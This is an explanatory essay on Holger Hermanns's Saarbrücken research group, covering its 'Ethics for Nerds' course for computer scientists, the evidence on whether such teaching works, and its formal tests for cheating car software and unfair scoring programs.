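# Holger Hermanns's research group and the teaching of ethics to computer scientists in Saarbrücken

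## Who is in the group, and why did a verification professor start an ethics course?

Holger Hermanns is a professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, where he holds the Chair of Dependable Systems and Software. He works on formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a system meets a precise specification or to find a case where it does not. In the mid-2010s he started a course called "Ethics for Nerds", which introduces computer science students to moral philosophy and careful argument. Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz, who both studied computer science and philosophy, joined him in teaching it. The three have since published together on cheating software, unfair automated decisions and the human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI).

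### The chair and its field

On its home page, Saarland University's chair of *Dependable Systems and Software* calls a system dependable if its users can "justifiably" rely on what it does for them. People rely on a car's brakes out of habit, but an engineer should be able to justify relying on them. The chair looks for such justifications at the design stage. Much of its work concerns concurrent systems, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other, and embedded systems, the small computers inside cars, satellites or household devices.

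*Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (Hermanns and Steffen, 2025), an interview by Barbara Steffen of METAFrame Technologies, discusses the battery charger of an electric bicycle. An owner might want the charger to stop at 70 per cent instead of 100 so that the battery lasts longer. But an owner who can rewrite the software without limits might overcharge the battery by mistake and start a fire. The property to check is therefore something like "whenever the battery is at its safe limit, the charging current is off".

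To verify this, one first describes the charger as a set of states (how full the battery is, whether current flows, what the program does next) and the steps that lead from one state to another. If the number of states is finite, a computer can then check every state the charger can reach. If the property holds in all of them, it is proved for the model. Otherwise, the computer prints the steps that lead to a state where the property fails. For instance, the charge might pass the limit between measurements because the software measures the battery only every ten minutes. Ordinary testing covers only some charging sessions and may miss the bad one, whereas the proof covers every session in the model. A real battery can still catch fire if it overheats for a reason the model leaves out.

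Many of the chair's questions concern likelihood rather than a yes or no. For example, a wireless bicycle brake sends its signal by radio, and radio messages sometimes get lost, so it is useful to know how likely the brake is to respond too late. Schloss Dagstuhl (2025) mentions such brakes among the unusual applications of Hermanns's research, along with the stability of power grids and the energy use of small satellites flying in fleets.

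Hermanns has been a professor in Saarbrücken since 2003, after posts in Erlangen, Twente and Grenoble, and is a former dean of his faculty. On 1 May 2025 he also became Scientific Director of Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre in the Saarland countryside that hosts small seminars for computer scientists from all over the world and runs dblp, the field's main bibliography. He still holds his chair, according to Academia Europaea's *Holger Hermanns*, a short biography that he last edited in October 2025.

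### The space objects

Verification researchers can prove that a system meets its specification without asking what the system is for. Hermanns was well into his career before this began to trouble him. Christine Prußky reports his account of how it happened in *Ethics for Nerds*, an article for the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. He was helping to prepare a major research proposal when he learned, very late in the process, that one of its most important application studies would be the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects". Nobody made clear to him whether this meant space debris or, in his words, "Star Wars". He was alarmed and asked his colleagues what they thought, and he says this was how the course began.

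He had run into what ethicists call dual use, where the same knowledge or technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A dead satellite is a non-cooperating object because it does not answer commands or hold still for the craft that comes to remove it. A working satellite is also non-cooperating if its owner does not want to lose it. A spacecraft that can approach a dead satellite and push it out of orbit can probably do much the same to a working one. Verification does not help to tell the two cases apart, because the same proof shows that the manoeuvre succeeds in both. Making the system more dependable therefore also makes it a better weapon against somebody else's satellite.

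Hermanns drew a similar contrast years later in the interview with Steffen, saying that a knife is obviously dangerous, whereas the ways people might misuse AI are indirect and hard to pinpoint. He wants the course to ensure that the computer scientists his university trains behave in a morally responsible way.

The story calls for some caution, because it is Hermanns's own recollection from some years after the event, and he does not name the funder or the partners, or say what happened to the proposal. The university has also given a less personal reason. In *Awarded the “University Pearl”*, Saarland Informatics Campus says the course arose from the observation that computer science had gained enormous influence on everyday life, for example through filter bubbles in social networks or AI decisions in hospitals, while the training of computer scientists ignored the moral questions. The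 two accounts are compatible, since a single scare can make someone notice a general gap. But the story about the space objects at least explains why Hermanns started an ethics course when most of the thousands of computer science professors who could have made the same observation did not.

Prußky reports that professors like Hermanns pay for the course from their chairs' funds, and points out that universities offer no financial reward for teaching across disciplines, although joint research usually brings both money and reputation. Even so, Hermanns remembers the start as fairly smooth.

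### Baum, Sterz and the founding dates

Kevin Baum, a philosopher, taught the course with Hermanns from the start. He first studied computer science in Saarbrücken, earning a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's degree in 2013 with a thesis on video compression. He then earned a master's degree in philosophy there in 2014. According to his CV, he was a research assistant and lecturer at both Hermanns's chair and the university's chair for practical philosophy from February 2015 until the end of 2022. His 2024 doctorate in philosophy, from TU Dortmund, deals with collective action, and in particular with how people can do wrong together when no single one of them seems to make a difference. A programmer who is one of hundreds on a large project is in a somewhat similar situation.

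According to Baum's teaching record, Baum and Hermanns first taught the course in the summer of 2015 as a proseminar, a small introductory class common at German universities, under the German title "Ethik für Nerds". In the summer of 2016 they turned it into a full lecture with an English title. This is why Saarland Informatics Campus dates the initiative to 2015, while Baum and Sterz (2022), in *Ethics for Nerds*, write that the university has offered the lecture every year since 2016. Prußky's "about five years ago" is consistent with these dates, as her article must date from after the summer of 2019. The episode with the space objects should therefore date from 2014 or the first months of 2015, though Hermanns gives no year for it.

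The first proseminar had ended by September 2015, when it became public that Volkswagen had hidden cheating software in its cars. The diesel emissions scandal therefore did not prompt the course, though the group later made such "software doping" one of its main research topics.

Sarah Sterz first took the course as a student. She completed a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2017, switched to philosophy and completed a master's degree in 2019, both in Saarbrücken. Prußky hints that "Ethics for Nerds" prompted the switch, but quotes Sterz as saying only that she finds it unacceptable for computer scientists to graduate without having heard anything about morality or responsibility. She began teaching the course in the summer of 2019 and joined Hermanns's chair that July. She describes herself on her Saarland University staff page as his doctoral student and the main lecturer of the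 course. She was still running it in 2026, when she posted the final grades for that summer's students on 22 October (Sterz 2026). She also teaches a three-day version for doctoral researchers at IMPRS-TRUST, a graduate school of the Max Planck Society.

Baum has left the university. In January 2023 he moved to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, as deputy head of a research department, and that December he also became head of CERTAIN, a centre for research on trusted AI. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Kevin Baum*, he now leads DFKI's group for Responsible AI and Machine Ethics and sits on CERTAIN's executive board. Since June 2026 he has also been a research associate in Oxford, where he works on how to put the EU's rules on human oversight into practice. *Kevin Baum*, his profile on the philosophers' website PhilPeople, also lists a part-time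 post at the technical university in Hamburg. On his old staff page, Baum writes that he will always be associated with Hermanns's group, "if only because of the lecture Ethics for Nerds".

### A commission for cases like this one

Baum and Sterz have both served on the university's Commission for the Ethics of Security-Relevant Research, whose task is very close to the problem that started the course. Baum was a member and its deputy chairman until 2022. He gives 2019 as his first year in his CV and 2020 on his personal website. He held the office by early 2020, when Saarland Informatics Campus' *SIC Scientist appointed to Enquête-Commission of the federal state parliament* (2020) mentioned it in announcing that he would advise the Saarland parliament on digitalisation. Sterz lists herself as a current member.

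The commission's rules appear in Saarland University's official gazette, the *Dienstblatt der Hochschulen des Saarlandes* (2022). Researchers should seek advice before they begin a project that carries considerable risks to, among other things, life, freedom, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The rules specifically mention work whose results third parties could directly misuse. In March 2022 the university added a stricter clause. If a project has a non-civilian funder or partner, or recognisably serves military purposes, the researchers must apply for a review before they submit the funding proposal. The commission then gives an opinion on whether the project is legally and ethically defensible, perhaps with changes or conditions, but responsibility stays with the researcher.

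Judging by the wording, I think this would have caught the space objects only in part. The duty to apply before submission addresses the complaint that the troubling application surfaced "at a very late stage". But it takes effect only if the military purpose is recognisable or a non-civilian body is involved, and in Hermanns's case the purpose remained unclear. He would have had to rely on the softer rule about misuse by third parties, which depends on a researcher noticing that there is something to ask about. An ethics course can help researchers notice this in a way that a regulation cannot.

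### What Hermanns says about AI today

Hermanns's interview with Steffen seems to date from 2023, with additions from mid-2024. Springer Nature printed it in 2026 as *Let's Talk AI with Computer Science Expert Holger Hermanns*. In it, Hermanns says his aim is to prevent the "disenfranchisement of the individuals" by cascades of automated decisions, and he places himself on the dystopian side of the AI debate.

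Hermanns's main argument is that systems that learn from data are extremely good at optimising for the average case, and that people should use them where it does not matter that other cases come off worse, "but only there". In an invented example, a university has 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom belong to an unusual group. A program that judges the other 950 correctly and all 50 wrongly is still right 95 per cent of the time. Hermanns wants strict rules for decisions of this kind.

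Hermanns's second concern, which has little to do with AI, is that people own their phones, cars and battery chargers but not the software inside, and may not even look at it. A manufacturer could program a charger to work less well after the two-year warranty runs out, and the owner would never know. Hermanns calls this "a gross mistake" and demands a right to inspect such software. He is most interested in attacks that the manufacturer itself has built in. Steffen objects that open software could create new safety risks. Hermanns agrees, and his answer is the checking tool for chargers, which would give owners a proof that their modified code respects the safety limits. One of his European Research Council grants, called POWVER, has focused on such questions, but he describes the technical problems as still wide open, so owners may gain the right to inspect software well before they have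 a tool that makes it safe to modify.

Hermanns is more hopeful about regulation than many computer scientists. He supports the EU's AI Act, which places special duties on systems that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and thinks it could become a model for other parts of the world. In a press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft in August 2024, he took the Act as a sign that politicians have grasped that AI "can potentially pose a danger". He expects more paperwork for software companies and, as a result, better software. He also defends the vagueness of some of the rules, arguing that it makes them harder for big technology companies to evade. This is the least convincing part of his case, because vague rules also trouble programmers who want to comply. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), a guide he helped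 write for them, picks out the relevant parts of the Act's some 450 pages and discusses which software counts as AI.

He dismisses talk of superintelligence. He told Steffen that AI is "artificial imitation" on a large scale, because the systems combine words without grasping their meaning. On a scale from 1 (systems like ChatGPT) to 10 (a general intelligence beyond the human level), he guessed that the technology would reach 2 or 3. The models of late 2026 are well past the point where he expected progress to stop. His case for regulation still holds, because a system does not need to be intelligent to treat 50 applicants unfairly or wear out a battery. Baum lists AI safety and AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) among his research interests.

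In his Academia Europaea biography, Hermanns calls himself "an outspoken proponent of proactive algorithmic accountability". He does not define the phrase there, but the charger example suggests he means that whoever writes or changes the software should show in advance that it behaves acceptably, instead of leaving others to reconstruct what went wrong, as courts were still doing years after the diesel scandal. Similarly, he cares less about whether people trust an AI system than about whether it is trustworthy, and he explains trustworthiness as an indicator of "justifiable trust". His chair defines a dependable system in nearly the same terms.

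## What does "Ethics for Nerds" teach, and is there evidence that it works?

"Ethics for Nerds" is an elective, open to bachelor's and master's students of every subject. It includes a fair amount of moral philosophy, but students spend much of the semester learning to write down a moral argument so that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is closer to logic. Students like the course, and it has won a national teaching prize. Nobody knows yet whether it changes what they do at work.

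### Why teach it?

In their 2022 article, Baum and Sterz argue that universities plausibly have a moral duty to offer such a course because of its consequences. Students who have learned to spot moral problems are more likely to notice one at work and to find a better option. Baum and Sterz draw on the value of information, a concept from decision theory that measures how much knowing something improves the expected result of a decision.

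Suppose that one program in ten has a flaw that does 100 units of harm, and that a redesign removes the flaw at a loss of 20 units. Developers who cannot recognise the flaw do best to ship every program unchanged, at an average loss of 10, because redesigning them all would lose 20 each. Developers who can recognise it redesign only the flawed programs, at an average loss of 2. Recognising the flaw is therefore worth 8 units per program. But it is worth nothing if developers would ship the flawed program anyway, perhaps because a manager insists or because they need the job, so the argument depends on whether graduates act on what they have learned.

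Baum and Sterz also argue that ethics education would help developers bear the responsibility they should. Under what philosophers call the epistemic condition, people can be morally responsible only for what they could know or foresee well enough. Baum and Sterz apply this condition to moral knowledge as well as to facts, so developers who never learned to tell right from wrong in complicated professional situations may bear less responsibility for the harm they do.

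Oddly, this means that if two developers ship the same harmful program, the one who took the course is more to blame, because she has lost an excuse. If the course had led her to fix the program, that benefit would already be part of the argument from consequences. So the epistemic condition adds a separate reason only if it is good for somebody to be answerable even when the harm happens anyway.

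This has some merit, because people harmed by software usually want someone to answer for it, and a developer who truthfully pleads ignorance can offer them little. It is also unfair to hold computer scientists responsible for their work if nobody has prepared them for it. But the prospect of preventing harm is a stronger reason to teach the course than either of these, and neither would justify a course whose only effect was to make its graduates more blameworthy. Ignorance is also a weak excuse when it is chosen, so students in Saarbrücken who could have taken the course but skipped it can hardly use it later.

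Baum and Sterz also argue that professional codes of ethics are of little use to people who cannot make moral judgements themselves. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society of computer scientists, states that its code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Members must follow the code's rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking them, but they must work out for themselves what counts as compelling. This argument claims less than the others and is the hardest to dispute.

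Baum and Sterz therefore aim to teach students to recognise moral problems in their work and to solve them or find help. Students should still be able to do this many years later, even if they never study ethics again.

### Moral theories, arguments and "sci-fi"

The course usually has four parts, beginning with moral theories and argumentation theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, whereas deontologists such as Kant hold that some acts are wrong even when their results are good. The course also covers virtue ethics, which centres on good character, and the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In Scanlon's theory, roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that permits it. In argumentation theory, students learn to reconstruct arguments from texts, spot fallacies and write valid arguments of their own.

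In the third part, students apply these skills to current topics such as surveillance, machine learning and the explainability of AI systems. The short final part covers robot ethics and what Baum and Sterz call "sci-fi" topics, such as superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people). They note that students are usually very interested in these.

Topics about the future of AI have become less prominent in the course. The 2017 course page listed an outlook on machine ethics (making software and robots behave ethically) and on how people should treat robots. The 2019 course had a whole lecture on superintelligence, but Sterz (2020) removed it from the exam topics because a bus strike threatened to keep students away. By 2024, the published contents no longer included the outlook, although Sterz (2024) invited students to an optional guest lecture on how to control AI agents much more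 capable than today's. The speaker, the philosopher Elijah Millgram, proposed that people should give up on control and make sure they can "get a divorce" from such agents. The public description of the 2026 edition mentions knowledge, fairness and autonomy, but neither superintelligence nor other risks from advanced AI. The course script may still cover these risks, but it is strange that the description leaves them out now that they no longer look like science fiction.

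Baum and Sterz assign few original texts. They found that reading philosophers was often unnecessary for these students and sometimes counterproductive, and that the time was better spent on exercises and real cases. They simplify the theories and tell students where they do so. Computer science students already know some logic, so the course has them write arguments in standard form, a numbered list that makes every premise and inference explicit. Students also learn the principle of charity, which means taking an opponent's argument in its strongest sense before attacking it.

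Staff grade how well a student builds an argument, regardless of which side it supports. "We test for skills, not for opinions," Sterz (2025) told students before an exam.

### The soap dispenser as an argument

Prußky mentions a soap dispenser whose developers had tested it only on white people, and whose sensor then failed to react to people of colour. Many people would say, "They tested it only on white people, so they acted wrongly." The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong. The following version, an illustration that does not come from the course, fills the gap.

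1. The manufacturer tested the dispenser only on light-skinned people before selling it to the public.
2. Anyone who tests a dispenser only on light-skinned people before selling it to the public takes an easily avoidable risk that it will fail for dark-skinned people.
3. So the manufacturer took an easily avoidable risk that the dispenser would fail for dark-skinned people. (From 1 and 2)
4. Anyone who takes an easily avoidable risk that a product will fail for dark-skinned people acts wrongly.
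5. So the manufacturer acted wrongly. (From 3 and 4)

The argument is valid: if premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, the conclusion must be too. A critic therefore has to attack one of those premises. An uncharitable critic might reply that nobody can test a product on everyone, but premise 4 concerns only risks that are easy to avoid. A charitable critic would grant that a few more testers would have cost very little, but object that premise 4 also applies to a manufacturer who could not have known that skin colour could affect the sensor, which seems too harsh.

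A defender could respond by limiting premise 4 to risks that the manufacturer should have foreseen. To keep the argument valid, he would then have to add the premise that this manufacturer should have foreseen the risk. That premise is plausible, since such sensors typically detect light reflected from the hand, and dark skin reflects less of it. Alternatively, he could keep premise 4 and say that an ignorant manufacturer acts wrongly but is not to blame. Either way, the dispute shifts from whether a soap dispenser can be racist to what its makers ought to have known, which brings back the epistemic condition.

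If somebody asks why premise 4 should be true, students can answer with a moral theory. In 2019, Sterz gave her students a recipe for applying a simplified version of Scanlon's theory, which works like a proof by contradiction. The student assumes that a set of principles nobody can reasonably reject permits the manufacturer to skip the tests. The student then looks for the person these principles burden most, here presumably the person who cannot wash his hands. If requiring the tests would burden nobody more than skipping them burdens him, he can reasonably reject the principles. This contradicts the assumption, so skipping the tests is wrong.

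Students find such arguments harder to write than they expect. In June 2024, Sterz reported that only 38.3 per cent had passed the assignment to write a valid argument, and that the rest had to revise their work.

### From weekly lectures to a mock review board

In 2017 the course consisted of a weekly lecture and tutorial, roughly weekly assignments and an exam. Students discussed topics such as filter bubbles, surveillance cameras, fitness trackers and autonomous weapons. In 2019 they also wrote an essay. By 2023 they instead did a project in several phases that ended in a group report (notices to students, Sterz 2023). Since the winter of 2024 they have read a chapter at home before each class and spent class time on exercises and discussion.

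Saarland University's *The ERB-Project* describes the current version of the course. Students act as an ethics review board, which examines projects for moral problems, and assess ELSIE, a smartphone that a fictional company called ACE wants to develop. They work through seven phases, most of them in groups of four or five. They analyse the product, apply a professional code and finally write a report on whether ACE should build the phone and under what conditions. Students must pass every phase to be admitted to the exam.

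The company's product document contains no lies, but its writers want ACE to look good and may not see the moral problems with their own product. This scenario is quite realistic, and closer to Hermanns's experience with the "non-cooperating space objects" than a textbook dilemma.

In Sterz's seminar at IMPRS-TRUST, doctoral students do a shorter version of the exercise, alternating between researcher and ethics reviewer. They also learn about the university's real ethics committees, which they may soon need.

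The main course has several hundred students, too many for its staff. In July 2026, Sterz (2026) apologised for late feedback, saying that the team had reached its "absolute capacity limits", and thanked the tutors for their overtime. Only a third of the students passed phase 4 at the first attempt that summer. More than 90 per cent had passed after revision, but Sterz added that the staff had marked as leniently as they could, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how much the students had learned.

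One tutor, Svenja Omlor, wrote a program for her bachelor's thesis that can check whether an argument is valid. It handles only propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units and links them with words like "if" and "not". It could not process the soap dispenser argument as written, because "anyone who" refers to people in general. A user would first have to rewrite premise 2 as "If the manufacturer tested the dispenser only on light-skinned people, then the manufacturer took an easily avoidable risk", and premise 4 in the same way. Omlor warned that she had never tested the program on many arguments and would not repair it if too many students used it at once. Even with a perfect checker, the staff would have to judge whether the premises are plausible, which is usually what people disagree about in moral arguments.

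The exam also requires less writing now; students had long complained about how much they had to write. Saarland University's *Special Exam Question Types* lists multiple-choice questions, gaps to fill and true-or-false questions with a choice of reasons. Students must also invent situations that meet several conditions at once. Inventing situations tests a skill, but filling gaps seems a step back towards the factual knowledge that Baum and Sterz wanted to play down. The public course page has no rule on using AI. A chatbot could help a group with its report, but the final grade depends on an exam that students write by hand in a lecture hall.

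### Prizes, evaluations and later conduct

The prize is weak evidence of the course's effects. The Stifterverband, a German donors' association for science and higher education, made the course its "University Pearl" for January 2019. Saarland Informatics Campus reports that the jury praised the important topic and the "catchy title". This qualified the course for the Pearl of the year, which the association awarded by public vote. Anyone could vote once by text message over 24 hours, so the result mostly measured how many supporters each campus could mobilize in a day. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture “Ethics for Nerds” at Saarland University wins “Hochschulperle” 2019*, Saarbrücken had drawn level with a project from Kaiserslautern when a record 6,756 votes overloaded the counter. The association declared both projects winners and gave each 2,000 euros.

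Baum and Sterz report excellent student evaluations, but students who choose an elective are likely to view it favourably. Prußky quotes two former students, one of whom is Sterz, who now runs the course. The other, Nikolai Käfer, said the course had made him realise how much power computer scientists have. He had not yet finished his master's degree, but said he planned to work only for technology companies aware of their ethical responsibility.

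As part of her doctoral research, Sterz surveyed students at the beginning and end of the summer 2024 course, and again the following winter. She does not seem to have published the results. Such surveys can show whether students' views or confidence changed during the semester, but not how they will act later in their jobs.

Research from elsewhere is mixed. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) tested a questionnaire on two samples of more than 460 computing students and professionals in the United States. In the second sample, those who had taken a computing ethics course scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and of confidence that they could act. But they also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve society's problems, which most ethics teachers do not intend to teach. The answers are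 self-reported, and the comparison cannot show whether the courses caused the differences or attracted people who already thought this way.

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, came closer to measuring behaviour by studying job searches. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, listed the companies they had applied to and stated their moral concerns. The researchers asked anyone who objected to military uses of their work but had applied to a company with military contracts to explain why. Most respondents put pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Many justified the conflict by saying that they needed money (one would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness) or that unethical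 employers were impossible to avoid.

The value of information is zero in this case, since these students could see the problem and applied anyway. However, the sample was small and had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so some students might have cared even less without it. Someone who joins a company for the money may also still object to a harmful feature later, and "Ethics for Nerds" mainly prepares people for that kind of decision.

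Abdalla and colleagues review two older findings that bear on the course's design. In one study, students in a computing ethics course rarely used the moral theories they had learned when they decided hypothetical cases, which supports Baum and Sterz's emphasis on skills. The other finding is that first-year students became more confident about handling ethical issues after an ethics module, but their scores dropped between semesters and recovered only after another module. Baum and Sterz want skills that last for decades without a refresher. The effects of a full semester of practice may last longer than those of a short module, but Baum and Sterz have no evidence that they last for decades.

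The gap exists outside Saarbrücken too. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) argues for adding ethics to courses on the theory of computation, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this produces graduates who reason ethically about what they build. If the shortage of staff in Saarbrücken ever meant that places on the course had to be allotted by lottery, Sterz could compare the winners with the losers some years later, and the students' own interest in ethics would no longer distort the result.

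### Should it be compulsory, and who should teach it?

In March 2016, after long and controversial debates, the German Informatics Society recommended that every degree in pure computer science include ethics. Hannes Federrath, its president at the time, told Prußky that programmers must consider the possible effects of their work and that it was outdated for them to isolate themselves from its social consequences. Universities are free to ignore the recommendation, and many had when she wrote.

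Hermanns could "well imagine" a compulsory course but saw two difficulties. He suspected that "Ethics for Nerds" was popular and successful partly because it was voluntary, and that forcing students to attend might be counterproductive. He also did not know which compulsory material it should replace, because the contents of the Saarbrücken degree are closely coordinated. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology in Karlsruhe who heads the German parliament's office of technology assessment, also worried that a course without a direct link to the subject could backfire. He thought that students must first become good engineers, and that ethicists should contribute to technical courses where the topic calls for it.

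The students who most need an ethics elective are probably the least likely to choose it. Baum and Sterz's own reasons apply to every computer scientist, including those who find ethics "wishy-washy". Grunwald's solution would reach these students and avoid the impression that ethics is separate from real computer science. But weeks of practice in writing valid arguments would be hard to fit into a few guest sessions in a programming course. A short compulsory introduction, with the full course as an elective, might be a sensible compromise. Making the present course compulsory would be impractical while the tutors are already working overtime.

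The dispute over who should teach is partly about jobs. Michael Sommer, who chaired the association of Germany's philosophical faculties, told Prußky that only philosophers with chairs in those faculties had the necessary expertise, so more ethics courses would require more ethics professorships. He complained that universities were instead moving philosophy posts to AI-related subjects, which weakened philosophy without strengthening AI. Martina Schraudner, from the board of the German engineering academy acatech, wanted students to become sensitive to ethical problems and learn when to consult other disciplines. She said "a second degree in philosophy for all" was certainly not the answer. But Sommer was talking about teachers, who may need far more philosophy than their students.

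Baum and Sterz take a position between the two. They argue that teachers need to know computer science, because students otherwise suspect that philosophers do not understand their work, but that the course requires much deeper knowledge of philosophy. They therefore expect a philosopher who knows some computer science to do better on average than a computer scientist who knows some philosophy. Baum and Sterz fit the first description themselves, but the soap dispenser example supports their view. Any good logician can check whether the conclusion follows, and an engineer can best judge what the manufacturer could have foreseen, but philosophers have spent a great deal of time on whether an ignorant manufacturer acts wrongly or is merely unlucky. Few people can handle all three questions, and a university that wants to copy the course may have more trouble finding them than finding the money.

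## How did a test for cheating software become a check for unfair AI decisions?

After the diesel scandal, Hermanns and other computer scientists defined cheating software mathematically. Their test slightly changes a car's official test drive and checks whether its exhaust gases change disproportionately. In 2023, Hermanns, Baum, Sterz and others applied the same idea to software that scores people, checking whether a slight change in an applicant's data changes the score disproportionately. The mathematics carried over almost unchanged, but defining a slight change is much harder for people than for cars.

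### A test that the software could recognise

Before selling a new car model in the EU, a manufacturer has to test its emissions in a laboratory. The car's wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. When the Volkswagen scandal broke, the EU used only one such test drive, the New European Driving Cycle, which lasts 1,180 seconds. Programmers could therefore write software that recognised the test, cleaned the exhaust properly while it lasted and did much less on the road. US regulators discovered such software in Volkswagen cars in 2014 and 2015, according to *Software Doping*, a dissertation Biewer wrote under Hermanns (Biewer 2023). Other manufacturers had cheated too, and had to recall millions of cars.

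Biewer contrasts the scandal with the faulty flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which caused two crashes and 346 deaths. Volkswagen's customers had wrongly trusted the company's intentions, rather than its competence as Boeing's had. A proof that Volkswagen's software met its specification would not have helped, because the software did what its makers wanted. Outsiders have to find this kind of cheating, but licences usually forbid them to read the code, so they need a test that uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

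The group calls such hidden functions software doping. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018), which Hermanns wrote with Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Bernd Finkbeiner for a conference in 2016, discusses printers that refuse ink cartridges from other manufacturers. A clean printer should print a document the same way with every compatible cartridge. But a manufacturer might invent a better file format that only new cartridges support, which is not really cheating. The four therefore limited the rule to standard inputs, in this case ordinary documents.

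The first formal definitions came from D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*. The printer rule cannot catch the diesel software, because the standard input is the official driving cycle, on which the doped car behaves perfectly. They therefore extended the rule to inputs close to the standard, and called the resulting property robust cleanness. It requires the two sides to agree on

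- a set of standard inputs, such as the official cycle;
- a distance d_in between inputs and a distance d_out between outputs;
- a threshold κ_in for how far an input may stray from the standard and still count, and a threshold κ_out for how far the outputs may then differ.

A program P that always gives the same output for the same input is robustly clean if, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

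d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in implies d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out.

For a car, the comparison runs second by second and stops counting once the driver strays too far from the official speed. Biewer gives the example of a car that emits 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the official cycle but 240 when driven 5 km/h slower throughout, so a small change in the input triples the output.

D'Argenio and colleagues also give a toy engine whose throttle goes up to 2, although the official test covers only values up to 1. The honest program always emits half the throttle value. The doped program does the same up to 1, but above that it emits half the square of the throttle value. Both emit 0.5 at throttle 1, but at throttle 2 the honest program emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. If a program's output may differ by at most 1 between these two throttle values, the honest program passes with a gap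 of 0.5 and the doped program fails with a gap of 1.5.

The rule that the battery charger supplies no current at the safe limit applies to each charging session separately. But robust cleanness compares at least two runs, so one test drive can never show that a car violates it. It also measures consistency, so a car that pollutes heavily on every drive is robustly clean, and only an ordinary legal limit can rule it out.

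Five computer scientists wrote the 2017 definitions. Baum, who had written one of the early informal accounts of software doping, was not among them. The five describe doping in words as intentional, but they left intention, the part of the concept that would interest a philosopher most, out of the mathematics because they found it too hard to establish. They mention iPhones that stopped working after an update if somebody other than Apple had repaired them, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. A violation of robust cleanness therefore does not prove that anybody meant to cheat.

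### Searching for a dirty drive

The definition covers infinitely many drives close to the official one, so testers have to choose which to try. Hermanns's group had already tested real cars on rollers, and Biewer reports that they uncovered doping in a Nissan this way, but they had no systematic method for choosing the drives.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) solved this with falsification, an automated search for an input that makes a system break a stated property. Each drive gets a score, the threshold κ_out minus the actual difference in emissions, so a negative score means a violation. The computer starts with one drive, changes it at random and calculates the new score. If the score has fallen, it continues from the new drive. If the score has risen by r, it does so with probability exp(−βr), where β is a setting of the search. If β is 0.5, it accepts a rise of 2 points about 37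 per cent of the time and a rise of 10 points less than 1 per cent of the time. Accepting some rises helps the search avoid getting stuck at a drive that is dirtier than similar drives but far from the dirtiest.

The search may take up to 3,000 steps, far too many for a real car. Rental companies usually forbid such tests, and outsiders have no reason to trust a manufacturer's own simulation. Biewer and colleagues instead used a phone app called LolaDrives to record ordinary road trips with two Audi A6 diesels, one registered in 2020 and its successor, registered in 2021. They predicted the emissions at a given speed and acceleration by averaging all values recorded within 2 km/h of that speed and 2 m/s² of that acceleration.

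The drives could differ from the official cycle by up to 15 km/h. Biewer and colleagues set the output threshold at the difference between the legal limits on the road and in the laboratory, which was 88 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre (168 − 80) for the older car and 40 mg (120 − 80) for the newer one.

| | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the official cycle | 86 | 9 |
| Highest prediction found for a similar drive | 182 | 11 |
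| Difference | 96 | 2 |
| Threshold | 88 | 40 |
| Score (threshold minus difference) | −8 | 38 |

The older car therefore fails and the newer one passes easily, even after 100 separate searches. (Biewer and colleagues once print 84 instead of 86 for the older car, but only 86 gives a score of −8.)

These are rough predictions from recorded trips, and nobody has driven the two cycles that the search found. A tolerance of 2 m/s² is large, since a car accelerating at this rate reaches 100 km/h from standstill in 14 seconds. The average for steady driving can thus include moments of hard acceleration. The estimate for the official cycle also comes from road trips, so the experiment could not have revealed software that behaves better in the laboratory, as it did in the diesel scandal. The experiment shows that the search can find a suspicious drive, but nobody knows whether the older Audi would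 fail on the rollers. Biewer and colleagues propose to try the suspicious drive on the real car and, if the prediction was wrong, to improve the model and search again, but they left this for later.

### From driving cycles to applicants

D'Argenio and colleagues had also defined a more flexible kind of cleanness, in which two inputs a distance d apart may have outputs at most f(d) apart, where f is a function that the parties agree on. Biewer and colleagues applied this version to programs that score people. The scoring program replaces the car, and each real applicant replaces the official cycle. The test searches for an invented applicant who is similar to the real one but gets a very different score.

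This is a test of individual fairness, the requirement that similar people be treated similarly. In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that the gap between two people's scores should never exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Biewer and colleagues use a toy hiring program to show why a fixed multiple is too crude. The program gives applicants a total score based on five marks between 0 and 1. In one example, two applicants differ only in their skill marks, 0.19 and 0.20, and receive total scores of 0.50 and 0.53. Biewer and colleagues consider this small gap fair, but the distance between the applicants is only about 0.0045, so the multiple must be at least 6.7 to allow it.

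In a second version of the program, a skill mark of 0.13 gives a total of 0.49 and a mark of 0.20 gives 0.67, which they consider unfair. But the distance is now 0.031, so the same multiple permits a gap of 0.21 and the program passes. Using a function f instead allows generous limits for tiny differences and stricter limits for larger ones. The f they suggest permits a gap of about 0.037 in the first case and 0.126 in the second, so it allows the small jump and flags the larger one.

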